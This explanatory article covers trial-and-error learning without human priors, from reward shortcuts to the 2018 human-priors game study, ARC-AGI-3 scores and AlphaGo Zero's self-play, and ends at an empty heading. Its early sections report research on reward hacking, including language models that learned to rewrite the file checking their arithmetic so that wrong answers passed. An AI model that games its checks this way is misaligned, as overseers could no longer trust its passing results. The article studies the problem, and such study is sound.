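# How trial-and-error learning without human priors finds new solutions and harmful shortcuts

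## What trial-and-error learning is, and what it means to lack human priors

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, an automatic procedure scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Nobody shows the program the right answer. Over the past decade, engineers have used the method to build programs that beat top professionals at the board game Go, to control robots, and more recently to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

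The same method has also produced many programs that earned their reward in ways their designers neither expected nor wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. They include both strategies that experts later adopted and tricks that earned a high score without doing the task. Such programs surprise people partly because they start without most of the assumptions a person would bring to the same task.

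### The loop of acting, scoring and updating

The agent is the system that observes, acts and receives a reward, which is the number that training is meant to increase. The environment is everything the agent's actions can affect, including the simulator and the software that computes the score. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In all the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers.

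At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a board position, a screen image or a written question. The policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The environment then changes and returns a new observation, sometimes with a reward. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average and adjusts the network so that actions from above-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely. The next batch uses the slightly changed policy.

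In a common form of trial-and-error learning for language models, the model writes a group of answers to one question. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 answers pass a check and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each passing answer scores +1.73 and each failing answer scores −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

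The learner receives a reward for what it does but is never told which action would have been correct. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with a child learning to ride a bicycle, who finds out what leads to falling or staying upright but is never told the proper angle of the handlebars. Reward may also come long after the action that led to it, so the learner's goal is to maximize the total over a whole attempt. For example, a drone that provides wireless coverage earns the most reward at any given moment by hovering over the densest crowd, but if its battery is low, it may do better overall by leaving to recharge.

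Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known. An agent explores somewhat when it draws its actions at random, and designers often add more exploration. Without it, the agent repeats whatever looked best early on. Trial-and-error learning differs from learning from a fixed set of examples because the agent's own behaviour determines what data it learns from.

### Two routes to the same reward

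A small calculation shows what the loop does when there are two ways to earn a reward. Suppose that on each attempt an agent either does the task as intended, which succeeds 60% of the time, or takes a shortcut that triggers the same reward every time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward is 0.6 for the intended route and 1 for the shortcut. At the start, the shortcut is 1,000 times less likely than the intended route. Each update multiplies the probability of each route by exp(η × average reward), where the learning rate η is 0.1, and then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one.

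Before rescaling, each update multiplies the honest route's probability by exp(0.06) and the shortcut's by exp(0.10). Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of shortcut to honest, so that ratio grows by a factor of exp(0.04), or about 4%, per update. The shortcut starts out 1,000 times less likely, so the two routes become equally likely after ln 1000 / 0.04 = 6.908 / 0.04, or about 173 updates.

| Updates | Share of attempts that use the shortcut | Average reward |
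|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.60 |
| 100 | 5.2% | 0.62 |
| 150 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 173 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 250 | 96% | 0.98 |

For the first hundred updates, the average reward barely changes. Then it climbs steeply, and on a chart of training progress the program appears to be getting better at its task.

The shortcut's initial rarity affects the timing of the crossing much less than the gap in reward does. If the shortcut starts a million times less likely instead of a thousand, the crossing comes after 345 updates, only twice as late. If the honest route succeeds 90% of the time, the crossing comes after 691 updates, compared with 77 if it succeeds 10% of the time. If the honest route always succeeds, the crossing never comes.

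The calculation also contains no term for honesty. If the 60% route were the move that every Go teacher recommends and the rare route were a move no human plays, the same 173 updates would describe a discovery. Whether a solution is a discovery or a shortcut depends on what people wanted from the task, which is not an input to the update.

The example simplifies real training in two ways. It holds the success rates fixed, although an agent usually gets better at the honest route during training, and it treats the two routes as separate, although one adjustment to a neural network changes behaviour in many situations at once. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, simulate training with a similar rule. They add an offset to the starting log-odds of each behaviour and let it build up during training, which amounts to multiplying probabilities and rescaling. They fitted and tested the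 rule on 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems and could also cheat. The starting rate of cheating did not by itself determine when cheating took over, and some models that cheated more at the outset took longer to reach the point where half of their attempts were cheats. The order of the problems and the learning rate also mattered, and repeated runs with identical settings differed by chance.

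A simpler experiment is closer to the two-route case. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for this kind of training, had a language model with about one billion parameters write stories about an ancient forest. They rewarded the model whenever a particular word appeared, which the prompt never mentioned. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of the stories before training and in half of them after 11 training steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps to reach half, "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45, and "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% when the run ended after 100. For the more common words, each doubling of the starting frequency reduced the training needed by three to five steps, which is the logarithmic pattern of the worked example. The rarest words fit it less well. Their starting percentages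 are probably rough, because they would match only one, two or three occurrences in 640 stories.

### Rare behaviours and the number of attempts

Actual training can only reinforce behaviour that occurred, but the two-route calculation uses average rewards, so it credits the shortcut in every update, including those in which the agent never tried it.

Rare behaviours become likely when an agent makes enough attempts. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in a million attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In a thousand attempts the chance is 0.1%, and in ten million it is above 99.99%. An agent that picks at random among ten options has about a one-in-a-million chance of making six particular choices in a row. A designer who watches a few hundred attempts before training will almost certainly not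 see such a behaviour, but it may well appear in a training run of ordinary size.

The number of attempts per problem matters for the same reason. A shortcut with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts and 6.2% of groups of 64. Deng and colleagues varied the group size over that range and found that larger groups can make the shortcut take over sooner. They also explain this by the larger group's greater chance of containing the rare cheat, which the update then reinforces.

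How strongly an update reinforces a successful answer depends on how the rest of the group did. Under the scoring rule for groups of answers, a success gets a weight of 3.9 if it is the only one among 16 answers, but only 0.77 if ten of the 16 succeed. A shortcut therefore spreads much faster when it turns up on a problem the agent cannot otherwise solve. Another part of the Prime Intellect experiments is consistent with this. The model earned reward for using a hidden word, "silver", and for following a list of writing rules. When a response had to satisfy every rule at once, which the model almost never managed, "silver" reached half of the responses after 38 steps. It took 77 steps when the model could earn partial credit on seven of the rules and had room to improve. Very easy rules also made the word spread faster, in about 50 steps, presumably because a model that already satisfies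 the rules can raise its reward only by using the word.

At the other extreme, a behaviour the agent never tries can never be reinforced, however much reward it would have earned, because a probability of zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Neural networks seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in 10^30 has the same effect in practice.

A model will not necessarily find an open loophole during training. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study cheating. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The group guesses that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to the next.

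### Human priors, and degrees of doing without them

A human prior is an assumption that people bring to a task before they have any experience of it, for instance that ladders are for climbing or that a race is meant to be finished. A learner without that prior has no expectation either way, so it needs many attempts to learn what a person would take for granted. It also doesn't rule out options that a person would dismiss at once, including both brilliant and absurd ones.

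Researchers use the Latin phrase tabula rasa, "blank slate", for training that starts from random behaviour with no human examples, although no system starts entirely blank. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces how game programs moved towards this kind of training in stages. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, belonged to a generation of programs that combined look-ahead search with a formula for scoring positions, and people built their own knowledge of the game into them. Later programs learned from data which features of a position matter. The most recent ones produce their own data through self-play, in which a system trains by playing against copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero, which began from random moves, came close to a blank slate, but its designers still gave it a good deal to start with, and a language model that goes through reinforcement learning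 starts with far more.

| What people supply | Go program trained from random play | Language model trained further by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The complete rules of Go | Few fixed limits: any text, and in some tasks any command a computer accepts |
| Reward | Win or loss, which the rules settle | A check that someone wrote, such as a known answer or a set of software tests |
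| Network design | A layout suited to a board, combined with a search procedure | A layout suited to sequences of text |
| Simulator | An exact copy of the game | Test software and files, sometimes a working computer |
| Human examples | None | An enormous body of text, often followed by worked solutions |

The bottom row makes the largest difference, and it has two opposing effects. Text gives a language model something like human priors, such as a sense of which answers look sensible and what a test is for, but it also describes how people cheat. Suppose a shortcut requires a particular command of 20 characters. A network that typed at random from 50 characters would produce it about once in 10^34 attempts, which is effectively never. A base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, was trained on many similar commands and may produce it once in a few thousand attempts.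 Human knowledge can therefore turn a shortcut that would never occur into one that occurs rarely, and training can then amplify it.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle together with the file that checked the answer, and the models could rewrite both. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then had the resistant models imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Roughly 1.2% of those solutions, fewer than 200, contained a cheat. Most of the larger models now learned to cheat, and two of them did so in more than 80% of their attempts at the peak, though Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. The examples came from a machine rather than from people, but human text can also introduce a model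 to a behaviour before any reward is involved.

A system that starts from human knowledge can still depart from human habits. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, a program that Meta trained with substantial human priors to play a version of the strategy game Diplomacy in which the players may not talk. Experienced players treat Germany as a land power, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France thinly defended. An expert who played against it found the opening extremely unintuitive but extremely effective in practice. He says he still does not play it in full because it commits him too heavily.

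### Proxy rewards, shortcuts and reward hacking

Designers can seldom reward exactly what they want. Some goals, such as a suitably polite tone of conversation, are too hard to put into a formula. Others are easy to recognise but are reached too rarely for an agent to learn from. In the video game *Pokémon Red*, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge, the first substantial sign of progress, so rewarding only badges would give it almost no feedback early in training. In such cases, designers use a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what they want.

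Dharna and colleagues recount how Whidden, a programmer, trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. To encourage it to explore, he rewarded it for every screen image unlike those it had already seen. The agent soon found its way out of the starting room, but then it settled in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing new images. Staying there earned more reward than travelling on to the next town. People assume without thinking that a ripple on a pond is not a new place, but the agent had no such assumption, and Whidden's reward did not supply it.

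A shortcut is a way of getting the reward without doing the intended task, and reward hacking, or specification gaming, means finding and using shortcuts. It doesn't require a motive, although the word "hacking" suggests one. The agent in the town had no information that anyone wanted anything else. For cases where the real goal can be computed, Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. In their puzzle, that means the test passes although the arithmetic is wrong. Most tasks don't allow such an exact count, because a designer who could easily compute the true reward would have trained on it.

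Shortcuts can come from a flaw in the reward or a flaw in the environment. A flawed reward gives a high score to behaviour that follows the rules but misses the point. In a flawed environment, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or a missing restriction lets the agent get round the task. Dharna and colleagues draw this distinction, and their account of a benchmark built on the game *StarCraft II* contains both flaws. Its designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One type of enemy has shields that grow back, so instead of finishing those units off, the agents let the shields recover and then attacked them again. This was within the rules, but the reward was flawed. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents exploited a flaw in the environment by finding a way to break the simulator.

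The distinction is useful because designers fix a flawed reward by redefining success, and a flawed environment by repairing a bug or enforcing a limit that everyone had taken for granted. Many cases fall between the two. The problem in *Pokémon Red* depended on the novelty reward, the animated scenery and the agent's use of raw pixels, and changing any of them might have prevented it. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

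Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process drives both the breakthroughs and the exploits. The two-route arithmetic is consistent with this, but it takes the available behaviours and their rewards as given, and in practice those vary a great deal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, even within a single experimental set-up, exploitation began as early as step 68 for one kind of scoring flaw and as late as step 478 for another. It tended to begin later where the exploiting behaviour rarely occurred alongside real success at the task. Whether the same process produces both discoveries and shortcuts in a particular system is therefore a separate question from what determines which of them appears.

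## A video game with the human clues removed

One way to measure how much human priors help is to take them away and see how much longer people need. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a platform game they built for the purpose. The player steers a figure across platforms and up ladders, picks up a key and carries it to a door. Touching the spikes or an angry pink creature, or falling off the bottom, sends the figure back to the start. The only reward comes when the figure reaches the door with the key.

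The researchers then made several new versions of the game with the same layout, reward and shortest route. In most versions, only the pictures changed. For each version they recruited 120 new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They asked the players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but told them nothing about the goal. Players had up to 30 minutes and earned $1 if they finished.

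### What each clue was worth

| Version | What the player loses | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | How to use a familiar object | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings masked | What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances masked | Where one can stand and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
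| Meanings reversed | What each object is, with misleading pictures instead | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Similarity removed, affordances also masked | The rule that things that look alike act alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden among decoys, meanings also masked | Which spots are worth visiting | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All object clues removed | All of the visual clues above | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

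The researchers replaced the objects with plain coloured blocks to hide what they were. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, because people know what keys are for. With the blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door.

The researchers reversed the objects' meanings by drawing the enemy and the spikes as coins and ice cream, the ladders as fire, and the key and the door as spikes and enemies. Players took about 40% longer than with plain blocks, probably because plain blocks give them no reason to prefer one object to another, so they try them all. With reversed meanings, players approach a coin that kills them and avoid a key they need because it looks like a spike. They have to learn that these expectations are false before they can explore without them, as players with plain blocks do from the start.

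An affordance is an action that an object allows, such as walking on a floor or climbing a ladder. The researchers masked affordances by filling the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders. Players could still recognise the key and the door, but couldn't see where to stand. Even then, a player who discovered that one texture was solid could look for the same texture elsewhere. In the version without similarity, every platform and ladder had its own texture, so players couldn't apply what they learned about one to the others.

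In the version with decoys, coloured blocks covered every spot on the platforms, and most of them did nothing. The plain blocks in the masked game had stood out from the background, so players knew where to look but not what they would find.

Two of the changes were made to games that had already been altered, which affects how to compare them. Hiding the objects added 3.4 minutes to the game with masked meanings, and removing similarity added 2.9 minutes to the game with masked affordances. Dubey and colleagues rank the object prior first and similarity second, mainly because players died more often without the object prior. They also point out that infants acquire these priors in roughly the same order, starting with a primitive notion of objects at about two months. The match is suggestive at most, because it covers only four priors, and two of them, meaning and affordance, were about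 equally important.

With all the object clues gone, people moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because people who quit had no finishing time. These players still had some priors, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the figure left. In a version with every picture intact, rotating the game by 90 degrees so that things fell sideways raised the average time to nearly 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

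### The agent that did not need most of the clues

The main game was too large for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so the researchers compared people and agents on a simpler game in which a robot climbs to a princess while avoiding enemies and fire. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty took about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs on a version that disguised what objects were and how they could be used. An agent trained from scratch took about 4 million inputs on either version.

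The agent used a curiosity-driven algorithm, which adds a reward for reaching outcomes the agent failed to predict. It needed this extra reward because the game gives none until the end. A standard algorithm without curiosity did not come close to finishing the game in 10 million steps.

The agent therefore needed roughly 1,300 times as many inputs as people did with the clues, and about 600 times as many as they did without them. This difference in required experience is called the sample-efficiency gap. The figures are rough. Three thousand inputs in under a minute is more than 50 a second, so the count presumably includes many inputs from a single held key rather than only separate decisions. It also leaves out the years the human players had already spent learning about objects, whereas the agent started with no experience.

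Another reason for testing an agent was that a redrawn game might simply be harder to process visually, in which case people's slower times would show little about priors. On further versions of the small game, the agent took about as long with meanings, objects or affordances masked as it did on the original. It slowed down only when similarity was removed, needing nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image. Such a network treats similar-looking things the same way from the start, so even this agent had one assumption supplied by humans.

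This is evidence about one algorithm on one small game. The averages cover only the five runs that succeeded, so they leave out any failures and probably overstate how well the agent did. Nobody could check whether removing the clues would have made as little difference to an agent in the main game, because no agent could finish it. People could finish it even with every object clue gone. At 50 inputs a second, their 20 minutes would be about 60,000 inputs, still far below 4 million. Visual priors therefore probably explain only part of the gap, and the rest may come from things the players kept, such as their sense of gravity, memory and ability to plan.

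### How a prior can hide the reward

Priors speed up a search by ruling out most of the options. Suppose a task takes ten correct moves in a row, with six options at each step. There are 6^10, or about 60 million, possible sequences. A player who dismisses four of the six options each time, because they look pointless or dangerous, has only 2^10, or 1,024, sequences left to try. But if the player dismisses any of the ten correct moves, the solution isn't among those 1,024.

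Dubey and colleagues built another small game to show that prior assumptions can also hurt players. It contained a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward. The researchers designed the game to produce this result, and the factor of four depends on how much reward they chose to hide. But the game does show that a program can beat people without learning anything if the reward lies where people see no reason to look.

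### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games as a test

The agents in the 2018 experiment are long out of date. The best current comparison between people and machines on unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests progress towards general AI, released the set in March 2026 and describes its design in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

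The designers allowed only a few priors: basic geometry and physics, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals. They left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". In the terms of the 2018 experiment, ARC-AGI-3 removes meanings but keeps objects. To make winning by luck unlikely, the designers rejected levels that a random player would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

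To calibrate the games, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidates. Ten people tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person takes by the number the AI system takes, then squaring the result. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people, partly so that a system that finds a two-action exploit in a 20-action level can't distort the average. For its official leaderboard, the foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. A system that finished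 at that limit would score only about 4% for the level, so long trial and error scores very little.

### Explorers and language models

Systems built around exploration did best at first. In the summer of 2025, the foundation held a preview contest with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, came from the research group Tufa Labs and scored 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to train a small convolutional network to predict which actions would change the screen, and then favoured those actions. Its proxy, screen changes, resembled the reward for new images in *Pokémon Red*, but it suited these games better because their scenery doesn't move by itself. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that linked them. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.

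*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the contest's time limits allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, and that the number of actions only broke ties between entrants that completed the same number of levels. People had little trouble with the preview games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 human players completed over 3,900 games.

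When the full benchmark appeared, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This score can't be compared directly with the explorers' scores, because the games, the scoring and the limits on actions had changed. But it does show that training on an enormous amount of human text had not yet given these models a person's ability to work out an unfamiliar game. Later models improved quickly, and their scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

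| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The December scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news article about results the foundation released on 4 December. The Standard column is the one to use for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness. Much of the remaining difficulty in the Standard harness therefore seems to be keeping track of what has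 already happened.

Unlike the explorers of 2025, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what rules they followed and which moves to make next. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It reports that brute-force methods still do, but that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

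So systems that start from human text have closed the gap in sample efficiency on these games. The action count leaves out everything a model learned in training, much as the 2018 count left out what the human players had learned earlier in life. Some of that training may also have resembled the test. The foundation suspects that leading models were trained on material from its two earlier benchmarks, and it warns that developers could train on imitations of the new games.

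Tufa Labs also won the foundation's 2026 contest for open-source systems, with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Contest entries run under tight computing limits and play a separate set of hidden games, so that score isn't comparable with those in the table. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, so the contrast between explorers and language models may be less sharp than it was in 2025.

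ARC-AGI-3 tests how priors help players much more than how they hurt them, because its designers built the games around basic assumptions people already hold. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, calls for future benchmarks to challenge familiar priors. Such a benchmark would be closer to the version of the 2018 game in which the ice cream was deadly and the key looked like a spike.

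## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go from random play

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Over thousands of years, people have accumulated a lot of advice about which moves are good. This advice gives Go players a second kind of prior, learned from teachers and books rather than from everyday experience of keys and ladders.

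DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built several Go programs called AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017. The early versions began by imitating 100,000 games by strong amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, and then improved by playing against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero started from random moves instead of imitating human games and became stronger than every earlier version.

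### How the program looks ahead

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes in the current position and the seven before it. The network produces a list p of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also produces a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win, where +1 means a certain win for the player whose turn it is.

The program could simply play the most probable move. Instead, it uses p and v to guide a tree search, which tries out moves, replies and further replies on an imaginary board. During training it ran 1,600 simulations for every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps:

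1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of Q + c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + visits), until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position, giving a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the winner.
3. The program goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each move on it and updates each move's average estimate.

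P is the probability the network assigned to the move, and Q is the average estimate from the simulations that passed through it, starting at zero. "Visits" counts the simulations that tried this move, and "total visits" counts those that tried any move from the same position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves that the network favours and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as that move's visits add up. The search therefore follows the network's suggestions at first and the results of earlier simulations later on.

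Suppose there are two possible moves and c is 1. The network gives a familiar move a probability of 90% and an unusual move 10%, but the positions that follow the familiar move average 0.1 and those that follow the unusual one average 0.4. The first 12 simulations all try the familiar move. By then its score has dropped to 0.34 and the unusual move's score has risen to 0.35, so the 13th simulation tries the unusual move. Because the unusual move leads to better positions, the search chooses it more often, in 72% of the first 100 simulations and 93% of the first 1,600.

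If the network gave an unusual move a probability of one in 10,000, the search would not try it until about the millionth simulation. To prevent this, during self-play the program mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the move probabilities at the current position. The noise falls mostly on a small number of moves, which differ each time. If an unlikely move receives a tenth of the noise, its probability rises to about 2.5% and the search tries it within 100 simulations.

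### How the network learns from the search

After the search, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities, π. In the example, π is 7% for the familiar move and 93% for the unusual one. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program draws each move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position from the game becomes a training example with π and z as its targets.

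Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

(z − v)² − π·log p + a penalty on large weights

The weights are the network's adjustable numbers. The first term is smallest when v matches the result. If v was 0.1 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term is smallest when p matches π. In the example, it is about 2.1 when the network gives the unusual move a 10% probability, and it falls to about 0.3 once p matches π. The penalty makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

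In the simplest kind of trial-and-error learning, a win makes all the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero is instead trained to match the move probabilities that its search produces at each position. Wins and losses affect AlphaGo Zero's own move probabilities only indirectly, through the estimates v that the search uses.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess because it checks how the opponent can reply, so the network improves by learning to copy it. Once the network suggests those moves immediately, the next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves with the same 1,600 simulations. Searching still helped greatly at the end of training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the final network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching and 5,185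 when it used the search.

The results of finished games give the program information it could not get by copying itself, because at the start p is close to random and v is meaningless. The network can presumably learn first to judge positions near the end of a game, where the result is almost settled. Searches that reach those positions then return useful estimates for slightly earlier ones, and so on back towards the opening. This requires no human games, and the opponent is always suitably difficult because it is a copy of the program.

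### The two training runs and the two matches

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, roughly 27 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day. The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games.

| Program | Started from human games? | Results against people | Elo rating |
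|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | None reported | 5,185 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the exact version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The version trained for 40 days won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master. The versions in these two best-known matches are easy to confuse. Part of the confusion may come from the paper's abstract, which calls the loser of the 100–0 match the "previously published" AlphaGo, a description Silver and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper for AlphaGo Fan. DeepMind's announcement of the program, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), also places the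 100–0 result after three days.

In both matches, each side had two hours of thinking time, as in the match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The ratings come from a separate tournament played at five seconds a move, but they agree well with the second match. With a lead of 327 points, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win about 87% of games, and it won 89%.

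### Predicting people and beating them

To find out what human games contribute, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human moves in games from an online Go server, mostly between amateurs. On a set of professional games, its top prediction matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3% after 40. The imitating network also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training.

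The network trained to imitate human players predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played Go worse. It also seems to have been worse at predicting who would win the professional games. This contradicts the paper's text, but in its table the imitator has the higher mean squared error, 0.207 compared with 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training.

This comparison doesn't show that training on human games hurts performance, because the imitator didn't go on to train through self-play. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it started from human games and then trained with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Its final rating was 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero's. But Master also used hand-designed inputs and other components from AlphaGo Lee, so the human games may explain only part of the gap.

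### What it learned, and in what order

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner who tries to capture every stone. After 19 hours, its games showed it had learned which groups of stones can survive and how to claim territory. By 70 hours, it played balanced games with several fights at once.

Go players memorise standard sequences of corner moves, called joseki. Silver and colleagues selected five that are common among professionals and found when each first appeared in training. At ten hours, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also use, in which a player invades the corner at the point on the third line from each edge. It later replaced that sequence with a variation previously unknown to people. David Silver, who led the project, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues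 that AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki that people play before it discarded some of them. The published timeline is consistent with this, but it covers only five joseki.

AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn about them very early. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, producing a zigzag that can run across the whole board. Beginners probably learn this sooner because a person who has seen two or three steps can infer that the pattern will repeat until something blocks it. The network had to learn how stones on opposite sides of the board affect each other, and the search had to follow a long line of moves to reach the result.

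A second program, AlphaZero, also rediscovered human knowledge of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. During training, AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings and played each of them frequently. It played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program with a great deal of expert knowledge built in, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

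AlphaGo Zero arrived at many of the same ideas as human players without seeing any of their games, and its network's first choice of move matched that of professionals about half the time. This suggests that humans understood more about Go than the Chinese player Ke Jie thought after he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke, then ranked first in the world, as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

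### Moves that experts had ruled out

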